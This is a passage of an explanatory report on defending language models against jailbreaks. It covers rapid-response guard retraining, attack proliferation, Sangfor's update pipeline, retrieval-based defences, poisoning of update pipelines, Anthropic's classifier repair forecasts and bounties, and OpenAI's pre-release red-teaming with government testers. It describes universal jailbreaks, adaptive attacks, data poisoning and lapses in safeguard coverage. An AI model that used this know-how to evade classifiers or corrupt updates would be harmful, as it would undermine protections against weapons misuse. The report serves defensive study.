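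The text patterns did surprisingly well for such a crude tool. For each example and variant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern, tested it and revised it up to five times if it missed the jailbreak or matched a harmless request. The patterns were strong against the original attack but weak against modified ones, which fits Cisco's practice of releasing a narrow rule first and a retrained detector later.

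All five methods raised the share of harmless requests that the system refused, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard's increase was small, but the test probably understated it, because the guard's harmless training examples came from the WildChat collection, as did the harmless test requests. The original guard had probably never trained on WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned one may have partly adapted to it. A service whose users write differently, such as one for programmers or chemists, could see more false positives.

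### How much proliferation adds

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of attempted variants from zero to 1,000 per family, using one observed jailbreak per family. When there were no variants, they repeated the original jailbreak until the training set was as large as it was with variants. The guard fine-tuned on these repeats let through 12% of attacks, averaged over the same-kind and modified ones. The guard fine-tuned with 1,000 attempts per family let through about 1.3%. Both guards trained on the same amount of data, so the difference came from the variety of the examples, not their number.

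Proliferation helped the other methods less. It roughly halved the success of attacks against the text patterns and the embedding classifier. Without variants, the defence prompt did better than the fine-tuned guard, but adding variants hardly improved the prompt. A developer's choice of method might therefore depend on whether it has a working proliferation system.

The researchers also tried writing the variants with models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest reduced successful attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though not every step up helped, and the other defences improved little. Producing many variants made a larger difference than using the best model to write them.

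### What a live attacker would change

Peng and colleagues prepared the modified attacks in advance, so nobody adjusted the prompts in response to the updated guard's refusals, as a determined attacker would. The researchers note that people who know how the update works may be able to design attacks around it, and that this needs further study. Their results show that a guard can generalise from one example to prewritten attacks, but not how long someone trying to beat it would need, which determines the time until the next jailbreak. Tests with fixed attacks also produced many of the near-zero success rates that Nasr and colleagues later overturned with adaptive attacks.

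*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports such a test on a guard for AI agents. After finishing the guard, the researchers reran their automated attacker and let it refine its attacks against the final version three times. Attacks on privacy and data flow succeeded 43.3% of the time without the guard and 8.3% with it. In the most difficult of the six risk categories, the success rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. These figures concern agents and a different defence, so they can't be used to estimate results for RapidResponseBench, but the difference between categories is a reason to retest an updated guard separately for each kind of attack.

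The defender in RapidResponseBench also receives every example promptly and with the correct label. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it to the user, perhaps with a check that is too slow or expensive to run beforehand. In practice, as with the jailbreak family that stayed on Discord for months, a developer may have no example to proliferate. Peng and colleagues recommend monitoring and bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses. They add that this works best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers.

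Even with perfect monitoring, a developer can't start fixing a jailbreak until someone has used it to get a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may therefore be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm. It is better suited to misuse that requires a long series of answers, because the developer can step in before the attacker has finished. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before anything dangerous. If, as Anthropic assumes, a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks to build a weapon, rapid response could stop even some very serious misuse. That assumption is less likely to hold for an expert who lacks one crucial detail.

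### From examples to hours

RapidResponseBench measures how many examples a defence needs but not how long an update takes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports update times from a commercial service. The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies sells a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that screens requests and answers. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated it with a largely automated process that resembles the one Peng and colleagues proposed.

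A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then spend five hours writing around 4,000 training samples, about half of them harmless. Checking the samples and choosing which to keep takes another three hours, and training takes six. The total is 16 hours, or 24 when the new version needs an extra stage of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand.

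To choose samples for an update, the system runs the current guard eight times on each new sample and keeps every one that the guard misjudges or is unsure about. It adds only some of the easy samples, favouring the type, harmful or harmless, that the guard already judges well. Adding these prevents the new version from overcorrecting. When Ming and colleagues left out the easy samples in two trials, the guard's F1 score fell by eight or nine points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

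Two of the updates show that a new threat can cause a guard either to miss harmful requests or to block harmless ones. The original guard caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, and the updated one caught 99%. The original already caught 97% of role-play jailbreaks, but it also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests, and the update reduced that to under 2%. Ming and colleagues tested on real customer traffic that they had kept out of training. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks reproduced from other researchers' papers.

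Between April and June 2026, the automated process added protection against 14 of the 15 threats Sangfor needed to cover. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models writing the samples were weak in that language, and staff took over. The process handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it cannot yet learn from a jailbreak that builds up over a conversation. Ming and colleagues did not report a test in which attackers adapted to each new version.

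The 16 hours are counted from when staff start confirming the threat, and exclude Sangfor's release review. In the invented service described earlier, attackers find a new jailbreak ten days after each fix. An exposure window of 16 hours would leave that service open 6% of the time, or 21% if the developer also took two days to notice each attack. With the same two-day delay, the old manual process would leave it open 27% to 37% of the time. Automation helps, but once repair takes less than a day, noticing attacks earlier helps more than speeding up repair further.

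The rule for starting an update also matters. The detector from *AdaptiveGuard* also learns from new attacks, but only when a request looks statistically unusual. When Ming and colleagues ran it on six of Sangfor's threats, it never started to adapt to two of them, because both consisted of misinformation in ordinary language. It did much better on the jailbreaks, which tend to have an odd form. Sangfor's process searches for clusters of at least 30 requests whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and also relies on customers to report what the guard has missed.

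### Retraining a detector as attacks drift

A developer may also face attacks that change gradually, so that no single one stands out. Piet and colleagues designed their study around this problem. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. For 3,000 of the jailbreaks, they drew ten prompts for each day from the archives of the website JailbreakChat. Half the time they favoured the prompts with the most votes, as a novice might, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, as someone who follows the latest methods might. They paired each prompt with a different harmful question.

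The detector was a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. Each week, the researchers retrained it on an initial month of human labels and all the labels it had produced since. They set its threshold to block 0.1% of harmless requests. Over the whole period, the detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for one they never retrained. Weekly retraining did no better when people labeled every request. On the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

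Retraining the detector on its own labels only worked with enough human labels to start with and plenty of data to retrain on. When Piet and colleagues used one week of human labels instead of a month, and retrained monthly, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks even with a looser limit of 0.3% on false positives, compared with 4.5% for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain did slightly worse than not retraining at all. The detector's labels are least reliable on those requests, so it would have been training on more of its own errors.

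The dataset may also understate the drift. The 3,000 draws from JailbreakChat came from only 76 distinct prompts, so each appeared about 40 times on average, with different questions. A popular prompt that a detector had already learned would keep appearing for months. The dataset also leaves out multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks that people kept private.

The detector did badly when the attacks changed abruptly. Piet and colleagues tried it on two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were not in the dataset. It caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, counting only attacks that drew harmful answers from a model. Training the detector on its own labels would not have helped, because it would have labelled most of these attacks as harmless.

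For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. When a request produces a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, combines it with ten other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers those too. A prompt that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful questions is probably a universal jailbreak. The system caught 51% of one unfamiliar type of jailbreak and 79% of the other.

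Active monitoring flagged 1% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the weekly detector did at its strictest setting. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 10,000 false alarms. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the detector's training data. It could also supply the early examples that Peng and colleagues' method needs. Active monitoring relies on a separate tool to recognise harmful answers, so it would miss a jailbreak if the tool didn't recognise the resulting answers as harmful.

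### Storing attacks instead of retraining

Several groups have tried to avoid retraining by adding each new attack to a database that the system consults when a request arrives. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which retrieves relevant examples of known attacks and uses them to infer what the user is really asking for and which jailbreak strategy disguises it. The developer can adjust the balance between blocking attacks and serving harmless requests. In tests, the system made strong attacks much less effective while rejecting few harmless requests.

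A few entries may be enough. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a defence that shows the main model examples of how to handle similar attacks safely. Four examples reduced the average attack success rate on three open-weight models to below 10%. The system could find a few relevant examples among as many as 50,000, so it may still be able to find new entries as the store grows.

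Researchers have also tried storing things other than prompts. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, save the activations that past attacks and harmless requests produced inside the model, and compare new requests with both. This requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside company selling a filter usually does not. For AI agents, *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes a new rule after each incident. The system then checks the agent's plans against its rules and blocks any action that matches one.

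*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that adds rules as it encounters new attacks. When a jailbreak succeeds, a language model writes a rule about the attack's form, such as a role-play inside another role-play. The rule leaves out the topic, so it can also apply to other harmful requests in the same disguise. In tests on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the system began with no rules and received attacks in batches of 20. After the first batch, the success rate fell to almost zero for all four kinds of attack. But Hu and Hooi sent one kind of attack at a time in a continuous stream, which makes the pattern easy to learn. They also report that the system withstood attacks that combined disguises to avoid triggering a rule.

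The rules made the model refuse more harmless requests. Hu and Hooi tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It wrongly refused 3.6% of them with no rules and 9.6% with rules for all four kinds of attack. They say in their abstract that such refusals do not increase as the memory grows, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. They attribute the increase to the component that classifies requests rather than to the number of rules.

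*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines stored prompts, summaries of attack strategies and examples of harmful answers. The system can also collect new material from the web and store jailbreak prompts that its check on requests misses but its check on answers catches. The request check caught 3.3% of jailbreaks when the store was empty and 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The check learned fixed templates almost perfectly from a few examples but did much worse against attacks that reword each prompt extensively.

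The system can learn from a jailbreak it missed only if something else detects the miss. In another test, Chang and colleagues looked at jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from a model. The complete system's check on requests missed 13.7% of these, and its check on answers caught only 15.9% of those misses. At that rate, about five jailbreaks would get through both checks for each one the system could learn from. The three models it protected were also old and had weak safety training; the researchers chose them to isolate the effect of the guard.

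A stored example takes effect at once, but checking the store adds time and computation to every later request. Hu and Hooi's system makes about three times as many calls to a language model as an undefended system and takes 43% longer to answer. *GuardrailAgent* adds about ten seconds to a request that passes both checks, mostly while waiting for an outside model, and costs about $0.009, or $9,000 a day at a million requests a day. It also wrongly blocked 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a conventional trained guard that caught far fewer attacks. A developer could use stored examples for the hours or days until a retrained guard is ready, then remove the ones it no longer needs.

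### Checking what goes into an update

All these methods learn from text that attackers wrote. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can submit jailbreaks that corrupt the update pipeline Peng and colleagues proposed, and that tampering with about 1% of the training data is enough.

A developer should therefore treat a reported jailbreak as untrusted material. Ming and colleagues kept a human at the start of each round, partly to make the process harder to corrupt. Sangfor's staff spend two hours on this and on preparing the examples, which adds little to a round that takes 16 hours or more. Piet and colleagues' weekly detector has no human check after its first month. That is acceptable in a study that assumes attackers are not adapting, but it would be risky in a public service.

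The developer also needs to check the variants that a model generates from each report, because someone who reads only the original report will not see what enters the training set. In Sangfor's process, a language model compares every generated sample with a description of the threat and sends back any with the wrong label. This model can make mistakes too, so people should read a random selection of the samples. Limiting how much of the training data can come from one account or source would make it harder for a single attacker to reach 1%, though an attacker with many accounts could get around this.

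Before release, the new guard has to pass tests on data that did not come through the same pipeline. Sangfor requires an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and allows a drop of no more than 5 points on any older one. Dividing the harmless test requests by subject and format would also be sensible, because a guard could block nearly everything on one small topic while its overall false positive rate barely changes. Cisco's practice of studying where the old and new detectors disagree could reveal the same problem in live traffic.

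If a bad update gets through, the developer must be able to undo it. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model instead of from the previous guard, so it can discard a bad version without carrying its faults forward. But each version reuses the training data from earlier rounds, so restoring the old guard is not enough if the corrupted samples remain in that data. To delete them and retrain, the developer needs a record of which report produced which samples. If the detector uses a store of attacks or rules instead, deleting the bad entry and anything the system derived from it takes effect immediately.

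## Anthropic's 2025 plan for fixing jailbreaks within days

Anthropic adopted proliferation as one of its repair methods in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic science or engineering education obtain or make a weapon capable of mass casualties. It therefore applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. These were stricter than the protections its earlier models had needed. Anthropic's safeguards report from that month included repair times, test results and a forecast of how often serious jailbreaks would be publicly available.

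### How fast is fast enough

Under the policy, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to stop the system from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy called this rapid remediation and set no deadline in hours or days, so the time allowed for a fix depends on how much help an attacker needs. Fixing a jailbreak after two days would interrupt the project early on if a non-expert needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumed, but would be too late if one long session were enough.

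The new classifiers dealt only with biological weapons at first, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that it was not trying to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It set no numerical safety target, because nobody can measure the risk well enough, and aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the most likely routes to a weapon. When Anthropic first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it wanted to end that.

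The main obstacle was Anthropic's original pair of safeguard classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written set of rules that divides uses of the model into prohibited ones, acceptable ones on topics close to weapons, and clearly harmless ones. Anthropic used the rules to generate example requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on these examples to block the prohibited kind.

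Anthropic planned to learn about new jailbreaks from slower, more powerful classifiers that reviewed conversations afterwards, and from contractors who watched public forums and black markets. It also paid for reports, at first offering invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). After the launch, it moved the bounty to Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on public websites. The safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 for payments. A skilled person who needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour at the top payment.

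By February 2026 the maximum reward was $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get answers to eight biological questions. They can be paid for a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions, which gives them a reason to report partial successes. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic later opened a similar programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

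### The public challenge of February 2025

The estimate of 50 hours comes from a public challenge that ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic counted 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question. Four of them got answers to all eight. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The 339 don't include anyone who failed on the first question, so the success rate among all who tried was below 4 in 339.

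Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a lower number. It describes a bounty programme, which appears to be this challenge, in which people found one universal jailbreak. The prize rules may explain the difference. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single one, so someone could finish without a universal jailbreak. On that reading, four people finished and one of them had a universal jailbreak in the strict sense. Eight separate jailbreaks still get answers to all eight questions, but a universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it should also work on new questions and is easier to share.

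In an earlier, invitation-only test, 405 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that got answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants how well they had done, and an attacker who doesn't know the right answer has no such grader. On the sixth question, everyone who succeeded needed at least 40 rounds of the grader's feedback. Even after getting seven answers, nobody got the eighth in less than three hours of active work. The time limit made the challenge harder, because it lasted only about a week and a real attacker could spend months.

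The successful answers were also mostly less complete than an unguarded model's. The grader gave points for details such as a temperature or the name of a method. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's score, and on the other they scored slightly higher. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they could probably have drawn out more detail with more effort.

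Anthropic's own caveats weaken the result as evidence about Opus 4. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Both changes could make the deployed classifiers easier to break.

### Training takes minutes and release takes days

To test its repair method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its past red-teaming and split them in half by date. It generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and ran the later half against it. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

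This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench, in which researchers prepared both the original and the modified attacks. Here, people were trying to beat a working system and could change their methods as they went. But they were adapting to the old classifier and had no chance to attack the new one. Anthropic also had thousands of prompts to learn from, whereas a developer facing a new jailbreak may have only one.

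The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On the biology questions in GPQA, a benchmark of difficult graduate-level science questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Few ordinary users would notice, because they rarely ask such questions, but biologists might. If every repair added 3.6 percentage points, five repairs would double the original rate. Anthropic expected to limit the false positives by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

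Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deploying it could take days longer. Anthropic's overall range for this kind of fix is 1 to 10 days. Training and evaluation together take at most 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is 11% of a one-day fix and about 1% of a ten-day fix.

Anthropic does not break down the remaining time, but the way it chooses a response gives some idea. Staff consider how widely known and how universal the jailbreak is, how much it degrades the answers, and what each possible fix would cost and how it would affect legitimate users. In the companion report on activating the protections, Anthropic allowed "days to weeks" depending on the severity of the threat. A jailbreak that only one bounty hunter knows about is less urgent than one on a public forum, so Anthropic may wait longer to fix it.

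A larger change to the classifiers takes longer because Anthropic usually runs a dedicated bounty on the new system before releasing it. Deep flaws take longest, and the safeguards report allows weeks to months for them. In October 2024, Anthropic planned for such delays by keeping the ability to change the model's prompt until a proper fix was ready, though a prompt is weak protection against attackers who adapt.

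### One day in five to ten

Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10% to 20% of the time. It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if someone could readily find it with an internet search, so the forecast doesn't cover private jailbreaks. Anthropic gave reasons for its confidence, such as the difficulty of the February challenge and its ability to retrain quickly, but it gave no calculation.

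The exposure formula is W / (B + W), where W is the exposure window and B is the time from a fix to the next discovery. B is four times W if the share is one day in five, and nine times W if it is one day in ten.

| Exposure window | Time from fix to next jailbreak, for 1 day in 5 | Same, for 1 day in 10 | Serious public jailbreaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 9 days | 73 or 37 |
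| 2 days | 8 days | 18 days | 37 or 18 |
| 5 days | 20 days | 45 days | 15 or 7 |
| 10 days | 40 days | 90 days | 7 or 4 |

With a two-day window, the forecast holds only if new public jailbreaks appear, on average, at least 8 to 18 days after each fix. With a ten-day window, the slow end of Anthropic's repair range, that gap would have to be 40 to 90 days. The window also includes the time Anthropic needs to notice the jailbreak, so a ten-day repair means a window of more than ten days.

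The February challenge offers a rough check on B. A large crowd took about a week to produce at least one universal jailbreak. If a similar crowd kept attacking the live service, succeeded a week after each fix and published every success, Anthropic would have to notice and fix each jailbreak within 42 hours to stay vulnerable only one day in five, or within 19 hours for one day in ten. The bounty gives skilled people a reason to report privately, so B for public jailbreaks should be longer than a week, but one challenge is too little evidence to say by how much.

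The forecast was modest. If each jailbreak works for two days, it allows as many as 37 serious public jailbreaks a year. Over a three-month weapons project, an attacker would have 9 to 18 days on which a public jailbreak worked. Someone who collected questions and waited for the next jailbreak could still get a lot of help, though more slowly and perhaps with less reliable answers. Anthropic's case is strongest if the project keeps producing problems that cannot wait a week or two.

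So far, Anthropic has done better than its forecast on public jailbreaks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any public universal jailbreak since launching the classifiers and bounty in May 2025. The exposed share from such jailbreaks was zero, as far as the company knew.

The jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers privately reported to Anthropic "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent one, but it did not publish how long the fixes took. It met the forecast because jailbreaks rarely became public, and its ability to fix a public one within days is still untested.

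### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

The forecast leaves out jailbreaks that stay private, which Anthropic considered an unlikely route to a weapon. An attacker working alone would have to find a jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters, red-teamers and hobbyists looking for one. A buyer would need a seller who dealt only with people who kept the jailbreak secret, and would risk exposure in the purchase. Anthropic later added that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also block others it has never seen.

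Several later findings count against the idea that attackers would find jailbreaks only after defenders did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found universal jailbreaks with methods tailored to the company's defences. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the UK institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If one skilled team can find jailbreaks that a hundred bounty hunters miss, a hostile team might do the same without reporting them.

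Automation makes the plan more plausible. In the October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight biological questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

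Anthropic can use such a system to find jailbreaks before attackers do, and to test a repaired classifier in two days instead of waiting for the results of a bounty program. But an attacker with a comparable system would have a good chance of finding jailbreaks before the human bounty hunters do. Anthropic has not published what the system costs or whether it needs access that outsiders lack, which would determine how many attackers could build one.

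In 2025 Anthropic presented the review of past conversations as a way to spot jailbreaks that people were using. By February 2026 it had also given this work a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". The bounty finds jailbreaks that people choose to report, and threat intelligence finds those that someone discusses or sells where investigators can see, so neither is likely to catch a lone attacker who tells nobody. The contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have got into the right forums.

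Anthropic's count of zero covers only what the company knows about, like the count of the hypothetical developer who never learned of a secret jailbreak. It is good evidence that casual attackers could not find a working jailbreak with a search engine, but much weaker evidence about determined attackers.

### Harm from a short exchange

Anthropic's main analysis did not cover attackers who need only a brief conversation. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and spend months carrying it out without further help. It was not sure how likely this was, but thought people with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice.

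In one of its own experiments, Anthropic asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology to spend up to 16 hours writing a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it was given a third day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

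This suggests that the jailbreak had made the model much less useful. With only eight people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks weaken a model as much. It has since found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of especially hard science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%, while others left more of its ability intact.

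In one trial with Opus 4, people using the unguarded model scored 63% on their written plans after two days, against 25% for people with only the internet. A quick fix might also take about two days, so a jailbreak that preserved the model's full ability could greatly improve a novice's plan before Anthropic closed it. A good written plan is still far from a working weapon, and every participant made critical errors, which supports Anthropic's view that a novice would have to come back for more help.

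Mowshowitz argues that one exchange could matter a lot to an attacker held up by one or a few specific obstacles. Anthropic designed its May 2025 plan around novices, who probably face many obstacles.

### The next generation of classifiers

In January 2026 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers++, the redesign that examines each answer together with the request that prompted it. Anthropic reports that the original classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7%, compared with about 1% for the new system. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system.

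The think tank CNAS (2026) described this as the first time Anthropic's methods had achieved zero universal jailbreaks. But the 405 invited red-teamers had also found none in more than 3,000 hours, and participants in the public challenge then broke a version of the original classifiers within about a week. The new system's 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak are encouraging, but they do not establish that it is harder to break. The lower cost is a more certain gain, because a developer that spends less on each check can afford to screen more traffic or add more checks.

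Anthropic has continued to replace its classifiers. Its bounties between April and September 2026 covered three generations of classifiers in under five months, or roughly one every seven weeks. That pace falls within the "weeks to months" Anthropic had allowed for deeper changes. It also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that summer.

### Traffic that the classifiers never saw

In the safeguards report, Anthropic said it would consider any period when its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests to be somewhat worse than a period with an unfixed universal jailbreak. It expected such outages to be rare.

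The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much longer gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often poorly. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted staff.

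A model then searched the affected conversations for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but for eleven months those 50,000 people would not have needed to jailbreak a classifier. Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said that other, similar problems were now more likely.

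A fast repair can matter little when a problem is discovered late, as a smaller incident on the same platforms shows. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which ran without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks.

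### What remains of the requirement

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not clearly show whether models had crossed the policy's danger thresholds, that governments had done little, and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Many of those plans are now nonbinding public goals, and regular risk reports have replaced the one-off safeguards report.

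Under the new standard for known chemical and biological weapons, as Anthropic quotes it in the February report, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require restricting the model, quickly detecting and acting on misuse, or both. The developer should also make a strong case that these measures are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" with jailbreaks. The standard has no separate requirement for rapid remediation, but the word "sustainably" leaves room for a developer to count fast repair in its argument, since an attacker cannot rely for long on a jailbreak that stops working within days. A developer could also make its case on the strength of its classifiers alone.

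Anthropic says in its roadmap that it will keep safeguards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. The February risk report still describes a range of responses to new jailbreaks and the same four considerations for choosing among them, but it omits the estimates of 1 to 10 days and weeks to months. In that report, Anthropic said it was working on its repair times and would return to them in the next one.

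## Rounds of testing and repair before release: OpenAI and government testers

A developer can also look for jailbreaks before release. It gives testers an early version of the system and a set of harmful questions, and they search for a jailbreak that makes the system answer them. The developer reproduces what the testers find and changes the system to block it, then the testers attack again. A jailbreak found at this stage creates no exposure window if the fix works and is live on release day.

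OpenAI ran rounds like this with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) from May to August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and switched off account bans for them.

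In response to the reports, OpenAI trained its classifiers further, corrected how it enforced its policies, and closed gaps in the product that let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. Testing a classifier by itself would not reveal such a gap, because the text never reaches the classifier.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the type of document in which developers describe such decisions and the tests behind them, describes two monitors around the model. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see it. GPT-5, released three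 weeks later, used the same monitors.

AISI and FAR.AI tested both systems. OpenAI also hired specialists with doctorates in biology or related fields, and for GPT-5 it used red-teamers from a platform run by the company Gray Swan. All of them were checking whether the systems would help with biological weapons.

| System and testers | Time or attempts | What they found | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
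| ChatGPT agent: AISI | Four rounds | 7 universal jailbreaks | OpenAI patched all 7 and planned further tests |
| ChatGPT agent: 16 specialists | Not reported | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds | OpenAI patched each one or judged the content acceptable |
| ChatGPT agent: FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial bypasses | Not reported |
| GPT-5: AISI | Not reported separately | 1 jailbreak that evaded every layer, and several that beat only the model's refusals | OpenAI was still patching the full bypass when it published the card |
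| GPT-5: 19 specialists | 380 hours over ten days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content | The output monitor would have blocked those 3 |
| GPT-5: FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial bypasses, and a possible full one that made the answers much worse | OpenAI left some repairs until after release |
| GPT-5: Gray Swan | 28,367 attempts | 277 reported jailbreaks | In a sample of 60, the monitor would have blocked every genuine one |

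Neither card gives the result of a retest after the final repairs. The GPT-5 tests are a partial substitute, because they covered the same monitors with a different model. By the time GPT-5 came out, AISI had found another jailbreak that evaded every layer. The patches for the seven earlier jailbreaks may all have worked, but the system was still vulnerable to new ones.

OpenAI retested its reasoning monitor internally on a set that included borderline questions and jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. The updated monitor caught 84% of the harmful material, but about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. Because the test set was deliberately hard, these figures are a poor guide to how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

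The monitors made a large difference in the GPT-5 tests. Several of AISI's jailbreaks overcame the model's training without making its answers worse, but the monitor flagged the results. Someone attacking the public service would also attract attention. OpenAI reports that its systems blocked the Gray Swan red-teamers once every four messages on average. The red-teamers made about 100 attempts for each jailbreak they reported, which implies at least 25 blocks per report.

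OpenAI tested whether such signals would lead to bans by running two days of red-teaming traffic on ChatGPT agent through its normal enforcement process. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. The card does not report how long the bans took or describe a test in which attackers spread their work over many accounts, as a determined attacker might.

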